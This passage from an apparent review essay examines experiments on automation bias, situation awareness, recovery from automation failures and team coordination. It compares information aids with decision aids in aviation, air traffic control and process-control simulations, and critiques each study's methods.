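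The results are even harder to extend to more reliable aids. Few employers would knowingly install an aid that was wrong 20% of the time. An aid that was 99% reliable would make one-twentieth as many errors, though complacency might make each one more harmful. An experiment with such an aid would need about 2,000 trials per person to observe twenty errors. Researchers can instead study the first failure after a run of correct answers, as *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* did, but this gives only one observation per participant.

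### Whether the good advice makes up for the bad

By the break-even rule given earlier, a decision aid that is right 80% of the time is better on average than an information aid unless its extra loss on a wrong trial is more than four times its extra gain on a correct one. That threshold falls to about 2.3 times at 70% reliability, the level in the icing experiment, and to 1.5 times at 60%.

Parasuraman and colleagues give figures for aids that recommend. They had 100 young adults do the artillery task by hand, then with recommendations that were always right, then with recommendations that were right 80% of the time. Averaged over two equal groups, accuracy was about 83% by hand, 94% with perfect advice and 89% with imperfect advice. So even imperfect advice seemed to improve performance overall.

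Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone did the manual trials first. The order could also have made the aid's errors more harmful. Participants had just seen fifty correct recommendations in a row when the aid began to make mistakes, although the researchers had warned them that it wasn't perfect.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of people's accuracy when the advice was wrong. If they were right 94% of the time when the imperfect aid was correct, as they were with the perfect aid, they must have been right on about 68% of the other trials to average 89% overall. That is well below the 83% they managed by hand. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed 94%, and rises to about 76% if accuracy with correct advice was 92%.

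The wrong advice misled some people more than others. The study had selected its two groups by variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and noradrenaline in the brain. One group did better when the advice was wrong, and it also clicked more often on a button that displayed the distances behind the recommendation. Single-gene findings about behaviour have often failed to replicate, so the genetic result needs caution. The link between checking and better performance is more useful here, because it fits the idea that wrong advice does less harm to people who look at the evidence. Participants as a whole took longer to decide when the advice was wrong, which suggests that some noticed a problem.

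The study had no information aid, so it can't show whether one would have led to accuracy above 89%. It also counted all errors equally. In a real battle, choosing the second-best artillery unit might hardly matter, while failing to stop the most dangerous enemy unit might be disastrous. A decision aid could have higher average accuracy and still be the worse choice if most of its errors were of the disastrous kind.

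### Showing how sure the aid is

Designers may be able to keep recommendations and still reduce the harm from errors, for example by telling operators how likely each recommendation is to be right. An aid that is right 70% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time when its sensors agree and 40% of the time when they don't. A pilot who knows only the overall figure can't tell which recommendations to doubt.

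McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested thirty instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

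The pilots with updated estimates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reversals show that the estimates can help even after a pilot has acted. A pilot who follows a wrong command can still recover if she treats the command as a guess and watches how the aircraft responds.

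A confidence display is also information automation, although it describes the aid rather than the aircraft. It can help the pilot decide when to check, but she still needs to know what to check and have time to do it. Its usefulness also depends on the system reporting lower confidence when it is wrong. If the neural network confuses tailplane ice with wing ice and reports high confidence, the display could make pilots follow the mistake more readily. The benefit may therefore not carry over to aids whose reported confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

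Operators can also benefit from seeing information about the situation alongside the advice. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (Rovira, Cross and colleagues, 2014) reports this benefit for people who had to reassign surveillance equipment quickly. In Crocoll and Coury's experiment, people given both status information and a recommendation still did worse when the recommendation was wrong. Both findings could hold if the extra information reduces the harm from wrong recommendations without eliminating it. The results may also differ because not all information helps people check a recommendation.

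An aid can also provide information before it gives advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight. It compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots throughout the decision process. Continuous support helped them think beyond the system's limits, and combining it with recommendations made decisions faster. This suggests that designers can use both kinds of aid together, though a faster decision is only an advantage if the recommendation is sound or the pilot still checks it.

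### Whether the errors were comparable

An experiment can make two aids wrong equally often without making their errors equally serious. Suppose a participant must choose the artillery unit closest to the target, and the two closest units are 6 km and 9 km away. If an information aid wrongly reports the 6 km distance as 8 km, a participant who trusts it will still choose the right unit, but if it reports 12 km, she will choose the wrong one. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she will always choose the wrong unit.

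An information aid could therefore look safer simply because some of its errors don't affect the decision. This is an advantage if errors in the finished system will also be small and scattered, but it disappears when a single faulty fact determines the answer. The advantage comes from the errors and the task, and it doesn't show that people with an information aid were more alert or understood the situation better.

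A fairer experiment would give both aids the same fault. If a sensor mistakes tailplane ice for wing ice, the status display should report wing ice and the command display should give the response for wing ice. The icing experiment came closest to this design because each type of ice had its own response. It is therefore some of the best evidence that commands carry an extra risk and that status displays also carry a considerable one.

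The experiment's main weakness is that it had only nine pilots in each group. With groups that small, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. Having each pilot fly several approaches makes the individual scores more precise, but it doesn't make the nine pilots more representative. Small experiments that find a significant difference also tend to overestimate it. The agreement between three different tasks is more convincing than any single result, although it gives little indication of how large the effect is.

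### Accuracy and awareness

These experiments measured how well people decided when the aid was wrong, but did not measure situation awareness directly, so they test only part of the explanation for why information aids might be safer. A participant who follows a bad recommendation may not have looked at the distances. She may also have seen that another unit was closer but assumed that the computer had information she lacked. Her wrong decision doesn't show whether her awareness was poor, as in the first case, or good, as in the second.

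The design remedy depends on whether operators who follow a wrong recommendation have looked at the evidence. If they haven't, a better display or a requirement to check the evidence might help. If they have looked and deferred to the machine, they need to know when to overrule it, and an updated confidence estimate is more likely to help. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by stopping the task just after a wrong recommendation and asking the operator which unit was closest.

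Experiments of this kind can include awareness questions without stopping the task. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), participants supervised a drone and a ground robot during a simulated reconnaissance mission. During the mission they received messages with questions such as whether enemy troops were within two grid squares of a given sector. They also had to notice when a unit moved on the map.

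In some conditions, software helped participants recognise the drone's targets, which is a form of information automation. With this help, awareness and change detection were better and workload was lower. Change detection improved more, and workload fell more, when the software helped only after a participant's change detection had fallen below a threshold than when it helped all the time. This may be because doing some of the work by hand keeps people more involved, or because they get help when they most need it.

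This is direct evidence that an information aid can improve awareness for busy operators. It doesn't show that a decision aid would have done worse, because the experiment didn't include one. The questions also tested perception and comprehension but not projection, which Bainbridge's account suggests is especially at risk when operators accept recommendations.

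## Simulated control tasks with automation failures

An operator who supervises a changing process for an hour can gradually lose track of it, which can't happen in the same way to someone making separate ten-second choices. To study this, researchers let a simulated process run under automation for minutes or hours and then make the automation stop, miss an event or give a wrong answer.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that participants in an early experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) took longer to make decisions when they had to plan by hand again after using an expert system. The slowdown was largest for people with a "consensual" system, which Manzey and colleagues liken to an aid that carries out its plan once the operator confirms it. Having to approve the system's decisions doesn't seem to have kept these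 people ready to take over.

### When the computer chose, awareness rose

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber divided a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people shared these functions with a computer in various ways, and the automation failed several times.

People benefited most from automation that took over implementation while it worked, but they recovered worse from failures if it had removed them from implementation. Both results fit the usual account of the out-of-the-loop problem. However, when the computer selected the option, people had lower workload and higher situation awareness, although their performance improved only slightly. Bainbridge's account and the generation effect predict lower awareness in this case.

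Choosing may have used up attention that people needed for watching the process. Relief from work alone doesn't explain the better awareness, because help with implementation should then have raised it too. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) describes a 2004 experiment in which Kaber and Endsley again found better awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or implementation. Perhaps selecting an option takes thought while implementing it mostly takes hand movements, so only help with selection frees the attention that understanding requires.

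The levels of automation may also have combined several changes. Kaber and colleagues raise this objection to an experiment that Kaber reported in 1997, in which the computer took over monitoring and implementation at the same time as planning and decisions. The effect of automating decisions therefore could not be isolated. If the 1999 study had a similar problem, awareness may have risen because the computer helped with monitoring, which is information automation, and the result would then support the claim it seems to contradict.

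The effect on awareness also depends on what work the participants still did. Someone who generates the options herself has to study the situation, so she skips only the final comparison when the computer picks one. A controller who receives "climb to 35,000 feet" with no alternatives skips much more of the work. Automation that only selects an option may therefore harm awareness less than automation that also generates the options.

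Thirty people is a small sample for comparing several levels of automation, but the similar result in 2004 makes chance a less likely explanation. If the 1999 result is real, it casts doubt on the idea that recovery depends mainly on awareness, because the same function should then have affected both. Instead, automating selection was linked to higher awareness, and automating implementation was linked to worse recovery.

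### Automating one function at a time

In their 2002 experiment, Kaber and colleagues avoided the mixing problem by automating a single function for each group. Forty students searched a radar display for aircraft and cleared them to land. They could see only a small part of the display at a time, through a window that they moved with a keypad. One group of eight worked by hand throughout, and each of the others had one kind of help:

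| Function automated | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Moved the window around the display to find aircraft |
| Information analysis | Listed every aircraft with its speed, direction, distance and any possible collision |
| Decision making | Listed the aircraft in the order in which to deal with them, without speeds, distances or collision warnings |
| Action implementation | Issued the landing clearance once the participant had contacted the aircraft |

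The automation never malfunctioned, but it switched on and off without warning. It switched on when a participant's performance at monitoring a gauge fell well below their training average, and switched off when performance rose well above that average. Participants therefore had to return to manual control repeatedly, but usually when they had some attention to spare, whereas a real failure may come at a much worse time.

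People adapted better to automated acquisition and implementation than to automated analysis and decision making. This result conflicts with the original claim that analysis is one of the safer functions to automate. The more helpful automation relieved people of searching and clicking, while the less helpful automation gave them tables to read and interpret.

However, the experimenters showed six aircraft at a time to the groups with automated analysis or decision making, and only five to the groups with automated acquisition or implementation. They did this to equalise workload, based on ratings from four participants in a pilot test. But they scored performance mainly by the percentage of aircraft cleared, and an extra aircraft makes a high percentage harder to reach, so this difference may account for part of the result.

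*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) used a similar task with another forty people. While the automation was on, people performed better with automated acquisition than with automated decision making. They also performed better when the computer suggested switching the automation on than when the computer switched it on without asking. Clamann had expected suggestions to burden people using the more cognitive kinds of help, but found no sign of this.

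Perry and colleagues added awareness questions to a newer version of the task. Eight people each tried all four kinds of automation and manual control. The acquisition aid was a line that swept around the radar display and showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination for two seconds as it passed. The analysis aid was a table that included conflicts, and the decision aid also recommended how to resolve them. Automated implementation handed aircraft near the airports to a control tower, which prevented any further conflicts.

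Earlier air traffic simulation studies using SAGAT often found no differences between displays. One possible reason is that controllers concentrate on the few aircraft that matter at the time, so questions about other aircraft mostly cover information that the controllers have sensibly ignored. Perry and colleagues therefore froze the task three times per trial, marked the three most urgent aircraft on a blank map, and asked nine questions about each.

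People answered the perception questions better with automated acquisition than in any other condition, including manual control. Their total awareness score was also better than with automated implementation. But in the comparison most relevant to the claim, awareness was not clearly better with the conflict table than with the table that included recommendations. Comprehension tended to be better while people worked manually than while the automation was on, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

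The evidence is also limited because the 240 sets of answers came from only eight people, each completing ten trials with three freezes per trial, and the significance test treated the answers almost as if they were independent. The results describe these eight participants fairly well, but the test overstates how confidently they can be generalized to other people. *Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing* (Kaber, Perry and colleagues, 2006) appears to describe the same experiment, along with a pilot that used a less refined measure and found no significant differences in awareness.

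Perry and colleagues' results seem to contradict Endsley and Kaber's, but differences in workload may explain why. In the 1999 experiment, workload fell when the computer selected the option. In the air traffic task, the analysis and decision aids raised workload, which the 2006 paper attributes to the visual demands of their displays. An aid may therefore improve awareness only when it frees attention, whichever function it automates.

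Perry and colleagues also found that more aircraft landed safely while the automation was off if the aid had previously helped with acquisition or analysis than if it had helped with decisions or implementation. They suggest that people who had relied on recommendations needed time to get used to finding conflicts themselves again. This looks like evidence that information aids make recovery easier, even though awareness did not clearly differ between the analysis and decision aids.

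The landing counts may instead reflect how long each period lasted. Perry and colleagues note that the decision aid stayed on longer than the others, which may be why so many aircraft landed while it was on. Because every trial lasted thirty minutes, a longer automated period also left less time for manual control, so participants could land fewer aircraft by hand. Landings per minute of manual control would be a fairer comparison.

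### Three aids for diagnosing faults

The process-control experiments by Manzey and colleagues used a longer task and tested both a wrong answer from the automation and a complete loss of its help. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits by itself. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm sounded, and the students had to find the cause, order a repair and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair took. They also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a communications check.

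One group of fourteen students always worked by hand. The second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that also carried out the whole plan once the student confirmed it. After several hours of training, everyone worked by hand for forty minutes, then for three forty-minute blocks with their assigned aid, if they had one, then by hand again. The aids correctly diagnosed eighteen faults in a row, then misdiagnosed one.

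| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis, plan and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

In routine work, the aid that carried out the plan was best. It kept oxygen under better control, which is unsurprising because it did some of the controlling. Students with this aid also identified faults about seven seconds faster, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. They seem to have accepted it sooner. When a full check required them to test something in the system as well as read its displays, they were more likely than the other groups to skip the test.

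Workload also fell most with this aid and rose most when the aid was withdrawn. Students who had the list of actions identified faults no faster than students with the diagnosis alone, so in this experiment a recommendation brought little benefit in routine operation unless the computer also carried it out.

The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 students with an aid, while only one of the 14 working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. The kind of aid made no significant difference. All three aids contained the same mistake, so this is close to the fairer comparison proposed earlier. The result suggests that choosing their own actions doesn't protect operators from automation bias if the automation has already diagnosed the fault for them.

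However, the groups were too small to rule out a substantial difference. With fourteen people per aid, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose from 43% to about 90%. The mistake was in the diagnosis, so the experiment also can't show what happens when the diagnosis is right but the recommended action is wrong.

Eleven of the eighteen misled students had opened every reading they needed to discover the aid's mistake. They spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people looked at the numbers without taking them in. If so, measuring which displays an operator opens will overestimate how well she checks the automation.

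In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had checked and what the readings had shown. All 88 students had the most automated aid, so the experiment doesn't compare stages. Of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis, some hadn't checked enough, some had looked at the contradictory readings without registering them, and some knew about the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway. Experiencing a failure also affected students more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. Letting trainees see the automation fail might therefore help, although they still wouldn't know when to expect the next failure.

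After the wrong diagnosis, the first experiment tested how students performed when they lost all help from the aids. All three groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as before, and faster, presumably because of practice. Students who had made the repairs themselves got better at controlling the oxygen by hand between the first and last blocks, but students whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse. The difference reached significance when Manzey and colleagues combined the two groups that had made their own repairs. They call the evidence weak, but it does suggest that people lose, or fail to develop, the particular skills needed for the tasks that automation does for them.

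Another experiment from the same laboratory compared the diagnosis aid with the aid that carried out repairs, in 32 students who worked once by day and once after more than twenty hours awake. The repair aid protected tired students' performance better while it was available, but when they lost it, they took much longer to identify faults than they did by day. Students who had used the diagnosis aid showed no such difference. Although tired students were worse at taking over from the repair aid, they were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis from either aid. One of sixteen did so at night, compared with seven of sixteen by day, apparently because tired students checked more carefully.

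An earlier study of the same kind of task found the opposite pattern for recovery. In this 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, as described by Manzey and colleagues, people recovered better from a complete failure if the automation had been acting unless they vetoed it than if it had only been recommending actions. The people with the veto had also spent more time checking the diagnoses, possibly because the fixed veto period meant they gained nothing by hurrying, whereas the other group could start a repair sooner by pressing a confirmation button. But the result is hard to interpret because time pressure differed between the groups and practice effects were strong.

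### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

The strongest recent test of recovery, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), had far more participants. In it, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic, with about eight aircraft in the sector at once. They accepted aircraft into the sector, handed them off at the other side and looked for pairs at the same altitude that would pass within five nautical miles of each other. To resolve a conflict, they clicked on both aircraft, which made one climb 1,000 feet.

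Half the students had software that highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Eighteen of the highlighted pairs would pass close but safely, so the students still had to judge which pairs were real conflicts and act on them. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself and recorded each climb in a log. Over three half-hour scenarios, both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six, with no sign to the students that anything had been missed.

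Students with highlighting resolved the missed conflicts an average of 12.1 seconds faster. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, which is a third of the required separation. Expressed in standard deviations, the main differences between the groups were:

| Measure | Difference between the groups | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve a missed conflict | Shorter with highlighting | 0.46 |
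| Share of missed conflicts resolved | No significant difference (*p* = 0.14) | 0.21 |
| False alarms | More with highlighting | 0.63 |
| Trust in the automation | Higher with automatic resolution | 0.95 |
| Workload | Somewhat higher with highlighting (*p* = 0.08) | 0.25 |
| Engagement with the task | Somewhat higher with highlighting (*p* = 0.05) | 0.28 |
| Fatigue | No significant difference | Below 0.15 |

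The effect sizes for accuracy, workload, engagement and fatigue were calculated from the reported test statistics. The difference in recovery time is moderate. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with highlighting would recover faster than a randomly chosen student with automatic resolution about 63% of the time.

Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because the questions would have lengthened and interrupted the task. Students with highlighting may have recovered faster because they understood the traffic better, but practice could also have helped, since they had spent the whole session judging pairs and resolving conflicts by hand. Students with automatic resolution had to do this only for the six conflicts that the software missed, although everyone had practised by hand for half an hour beforehand.

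The students with highlighting may have intervened on weaker evidence, which would lead them both to resolve real conflicts sooner and to raise more false alarms. This could explain some of the 12-second difference without any difference in awareness. But the extra false alarms may have come from highlighted near misses, in which case they would be little evidence of how the students handled pairs that the software hadn't highlighted. In a real control room, needless climbs would burn fuel and might create new conflicts.

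The experiment also compares an information aid with automated action, not with an automated recommendation. The automatic version decided which converging pairs were real conflicts, chose the response and carried it out. The highlighting version did none of these, so the slower recovery could come from automating any of them. Every conflict also had the same solution, a climb of 1,000 feet, so operators never had to choose between responses, the step that is supposed to keep them aware.

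Griffiths and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an operator's state could predict her recovery from automation failures. The simulation paused every three minutes, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above her own average, her odds of resolving the next missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. They fell by a factor of 1.4 with a one-point rise in fatigue. These relationships did not differ reliably between the two kinds of automation.

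Students did worse when they rated their workload higher, including students whose software resolved conflicts automatically. This doesn't support the common explanation that operators recover slowly under heavy automation because they have too little to do and their attention drifts. Highlighting may therefore have a drawback, since it seems to have made the work slightly more demanding, and higher demand went with more missed conflicts. The students with highlighting recovered faster overall, but the advantage might shrink or disappear in heavier traffic.

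The results for trust were less consistent. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), the group's earlier experiment with automatic resolution, found that people were slower to resolve conflicts the software missed after their trust had risen, especially if they trusted it more than most participants did. Griffiths and colleagues repeated that condition with the same number of students and didn't find the effect. Across both groups in the new experiment, rising trust was associated with resolving more of the missed conflicts. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict the software's behaviour, which would also help them notice its mistakes. These differing results are a reason for caution about any finding on trust from a single experiment.

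In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, participants supervised software that partly or fully detected and resolved conflicts for them. Those who were better at detecting conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately when the software failed. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation depends on skills people acquired without it. However, manual skill left much of the variation unexplained, so good controllers won't necessarily be good supervisors of automation.

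### Where awareness, workload and recovery come apart

The most consistent finding is that people recover worse from automation failures when the automation has been carrying out the actions. Endsley and Kaber, Manzey and colleagues, and Griffiths and colleagues all found some form of this in quite different tasks. The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues is an exception, but its two versions gave people different amounts of time to check.

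The evidence that recommendations alone harm recovery is much weaker. Manzey and colleagues found that students recovered about equally well whether they lost an aid that only gave a diagnosis or one that also listed actions. Perry and colleagues found worse manual performance after the decision aid, but the length of the manual periods may explain it. An operator who carries out a recommendation herself still practises the action and sees its effects, which may be enough to keep her able to take over.

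This doesn't conflict with the finding that wrong recommendations mislead people in choice tasks, because following bad advice is a different problem from coping without any. A designer who expects the automation to break down should be most careful about letting it carry out actions. If the greater danger is wrong advice presented as certain, having the operator carry out the action gives little protection, because she can correctly follow the procedure for a fault that was misdiagnosed.

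Workload doesn't reliably predict recovery either. In the life-support task, operators had the worst manual control after using the aid that reduced their workload most. Griffiths and colleagues found that the same person was less likely to catch a missed conflict when her workload was higher. Both findings could be true if automation reduces practice over the whole session, while a busy few minutes reduce the attention available when the automation fails. Lowering an operator's workload could then help her notice a failure but leave her less able to deal with it.

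Situation awareness is the least well tested part of the explanation. The largest experiment didn't measure it, and the air traffic experiment that measured it most carefully had eight participants and no malfunctions. A better test would give one group a conflict display and another the same display with recommendations, ask both about the traffic shortly before a failure, and then time their recovery. Both groups could also carry out the same number of climbs and turns by hand, so that they had equal practice. If the first group still recovered faster, and its more accurate answers about the traffic accounted for the difference, awareness would be a much more convincing explanation.

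## Experiments on teams

The students who supervised the life-support system and the simulated air traffic worked alone, but most real operators have colleagues. A sector of European en-route airspace usually has a tactical controller, who instructs the pilots, and a planning controller, who arranges how aircraft enter and leave. Roessingh and Zon (2004), in *A Measure to Assess the Impact of Automation on Teamwork*, argue that automation unavoidably changes the roles in such a team and how its members communicate. Yet according to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation*, the methods designers use to divide work between people and machines almost always cover one person at a time.

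Automation can replace messages between colleagues. For example, a screen can show the tactical controller the altitude at which each aircraft will arrive, so the planner no longer has to say it. Automation can also give both controllers a shared picture, so that each sees what the other intends to do. If the software resolves the conflicts, the controllers have little to discuss.

Losing a discussion may do more harm than losing a message. When a planner asks "Are you going to climb the eastbound one?", she also reveals what she is worried about, and her colleague may realise that the planner has forgotten a third aircraft. An information aid that takes over routine reports doesn't replace this conversation and may leave more time for it. A decision aid could make the conversation seem unnecessary. If so, information aids would have another advantage in teams, because colleagues who decide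 together can catch each other's mistakes.

### What a team knows and how it talks

Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that their job requires. Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, distinguish it from shared awareness, which covers only what several members need to know. If the tactical controller needs to know that an aircraft can't climb any higher, but only the planner knows it, the team's awareness is incomplete. Shared awareness can also be inaccurate, as when two controllers read the same faulty altitude.

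Researchers often study coordination by comparing how much information team members give with how much they request. A high ratio of giving to requesting suggests that members anticipate what their colleagues need, because they share information before anyone asks for it. Butchibabu (2016) cites research in which teams that coordinated implicitly in this way worked faster under time pressure and made fewer errors when their workload was heavy.

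If every request gets one answer, a team that makes *R* requests and volunteers *V* other pieces of information has a transfer ratio of:

(*R* + *V*) / *R* = 1 + *V*/*R*

The ratio is one when nobody volunteers anything, so researchers read higher values as anticipation. But Butchibabu's definition divides total communications by requests. If the total includes the requests themselves, the formula becomes 2 + *V*/*R*, and a team that never anticipates scores two. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted messages the same way.

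Automation can also raise the ratio without making anyone better at anticipating. In this invented example, a new display answers most of the questions that team members used to ask each other:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 5 |
| Answers | 20 | 5 |
| Volunteered information | 20 | 20 |
| Total messages | 60 | 30 |
| Transfer ratio | 2 | 5 |

The team volunteers the same amount as before, but its ratio more than doubles. Even if it volunteered half as much, the ratio would still rise to 3.

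### Automating different stages for a pair

*The Effects of Automation on Team Performance and Team Coordination* (Wright, 2002), a doctoral dissertation, describes the experiment that bears most directly on the choice between information aids and automated decisions. Wright and Kaber later published the research in *Human Factors* as *Effects of Automation of Information-Processing Functions on Teamwork* (2005). Pairs defended a base against enemy aircraft. One member used reports from reconnaissance planes to classify incoming aircraft as friendly or hostile, while the other watched a radar screen and fired missiles. Neither could do the job alone, because the member with the missiles didn't know which aircraft to shoot down.

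Wright compared four combinations of automated acquisition, analysis and decision selection, with fewer or more aircraft on the screen. She measured how well the pairs defended the base, how much they talked, and how much workload they reported. Outside observers rated the pairs' coordination.

| Stage automated | Main effects |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Less communication in total, and a higher transfer ratio |
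| Information analysis | Higher coordination ratings from observers |
| Decision selection | Better team effectiveness when the task was easy, but higher workload |

The results for acquisition have the same pattern as the invented example. The pairs may have become better at anticipating each other's needs, or the computer may have removed the need for many requests. Counting volunteered messages separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

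Talking less could still be a benefit, because pairs who no longer had to pass data back and forth continuously had more time to discuss what the situation meant and work out a strategy. The higher coordination ratings with automated analysis are consistent with this, but they reflect an observer's opinion of how well a pair works together, not whether either member understands the situation.

For decision selection, automated advice improved effectiveness only when there were fewer aircraft, even though advice should be most useful when people are too busy to work out a response themselves. This may be because two people have to check the advice and agree on whether to follow it, which takes time and adds to the workload. With many aircraft on the screen, this extra work could cancel out the benefit.

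Four conditions are too few to test every combination of three stages, so the experiment cannot rule out that the effect of automating one stage depends on the help the pair had with the others. The results also do not show which pairs would have coped best if the automation had failed.

### Looking at a colleague's screen

Bolstad and Endsley had created the base-defence task a few years earlier to study shared displays. In their version, an "intelligence officer" identified aircraft from three sensors and an "air commander" decided which to destroy. Sixteen pairs worked for fifty minutes with their monitors side by side, so that each could see the other's screen, and for fifty minutes with a barrier between them. Half the pairs did the sessions in the reverse order. In half the pairs, the partners had read each other's job descriptions and planned a joint strategy beforehand.

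The shared display slowed the pairs down at first. Intelligence officers took longer to classify aircraft when they could see the commander's screen, which left the commander less time to act. But they were fastest in the session after the shared display was removed. Bolstad and Endsley concluded that seeing the other screen had distracted people while teaching them about their colleague's job. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since these pairs were already in their second session.

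Pairs who began behind a barrier did worst, averaging about 244 penalty points per ten-minute block. Penalties mostly came from letting enemy aircraft reach the base. Reading the other person's instructions and discussing strategy also helped. Pairs who did so averaged about 150 points per block, compared with 218 for pairs who didn't. This preparation took a few minutes and required no new equipment, so a designer who wants colleagues to understand each other's work might start with training.

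These differences are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. The tests compared the effects with variation between blocks rather than between pairs. Some pairs are better than others, and only eight pairs had read each other's instructions. The barrier blocked people's view of each other as well as of each other's screens, so some of the benefit may not have come from the display.

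The experiment also suggests that a team can have a high transfer ratio even when its work is divided so unequally that it is vulnerable if the task gets harder. In five of the six highest-scoring pairs, the intelligence officer sent classifications as soon as aircraft appeared and largely ignored the commander's requests, and some commanders stopped asking. Such a pair would have a very high ratio, but the intelligence officer was overworked and the commander was bored. Bolstad and Endsley expected the strategy to break down if more than six aircraft appeared at once.

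*The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1999) reports a second experiment, designed to keep the benefits of sharing without the distraction. Six pairs had no shared display, six could see their colleague's whole screen, and six had an "abstracted" display with only the parts of their colleague's information they needed. Partners in all three groups could talk to each other. The maximum number of aircraft on the screen was three, six or nine.

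With three aircraft, the displays made no difference to performance. With six or nine, pairs with the abstracted display had the fewest penalty points and pairs with the full copy had the most. The abstracted display also seemed to reduce the need for pairs to interact. This supports the National Research Council's view that a good information aid filters data and sends each item to the people who need it. An operator with a full copy has more information but has to find the relevant part herself when she is busiest.

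Bolstad and Endsley presented both experiments as research on team situation awareness, but they inferred awareness from points, decision times and communication. The pairs with the abstracted display may have understood the situation better, or they may have found the information they needed more quickly without remembering any more of it.

### When less talk helps

In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) studied teams of three whose members each controlled three simulated robotic vehicles. When an unknown contact appeared on a map, the team had to send a scout to identify it, then deliver aid if it was friendly or neutralise it if it was a threat. Team members communicated by typing messages.

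In one experiment, ten teams controlled scouts and two other types of vehicle. In some sessions each member controlled all the vehicles of one type, and in others each member had one vehicle of every type. Specialised teams were faster overall, but teams whose members had every type coped better when contacts arrived in unpredictable bursts. However, these teams often sent two vehicles to the same contact while leaving another unattended. Teams that typed fewer messages also coordinated worse, taking longer to assign vehicles to contacts (a moderate correlation of about −0.43).

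A second experiment gave 24 flexible teams tools that showed which contacts nobody had claimed. In one condition, the icon for a contact shrank and turned white once someone had assigned a vehicle to it. In another, a list showed the contacts that still needed a vehicle. Teams also worked with both tools and with neither:

| Average per session | Neither | Changed icons | List | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
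| Time to deal with a contact | 292 s | 277 s | 262 s | 242 s |
| Messages sent | 13.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Time spent checking colleagues' vehicles | 261 s | 232 s | 225 s | 206 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 45.9 |

With both tools, teams sent 64% fewer messages and dealt with contacts 17% faster. Workload fell slightly, by about four points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. The changed icons reduced duplicated work more than the list did, although people complained that a white icon no longer showed the contact's type.

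The two experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that less talk is a gain when team members can see who has claimed each contact, because they have less need to ask. Without such tools, members of a quiet team may not know what the others are doing. The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of coordination unless researchers also know what information people received by other means.

The tools mainly replaced messages in which people said what they were doing or planned to do. But teams discussed strategy most when they had no tools, so there is no sign that they used the time they saved to plan together. They had already spent five minutes discussing strategy before the test sessions, and typing may have discouraged longer conversations. Even so, designers shouldn't assume that a team will replace routine messages with more useful ones.

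Both tools were information aids because they left people to decide who should take each contact. A decision aid could have assigned the vehicles itself and might have eliminated the duplicated work. Gao and colleagues didn't test one, so their results show the value of an information aid over no aid, not over automated decisions.

In a 2017 dissertation on teams with a computer-controlled teammate, Demir found that performance was highest when coordination was moderately stable but still flexible. A team that always exchanges the same information in the same order may be efficient on a normal day but struggle when something unexpected happens. If automation encourages such a routine, the harm might appear only when the automation fails.

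### Cockpit crews with an autopilot

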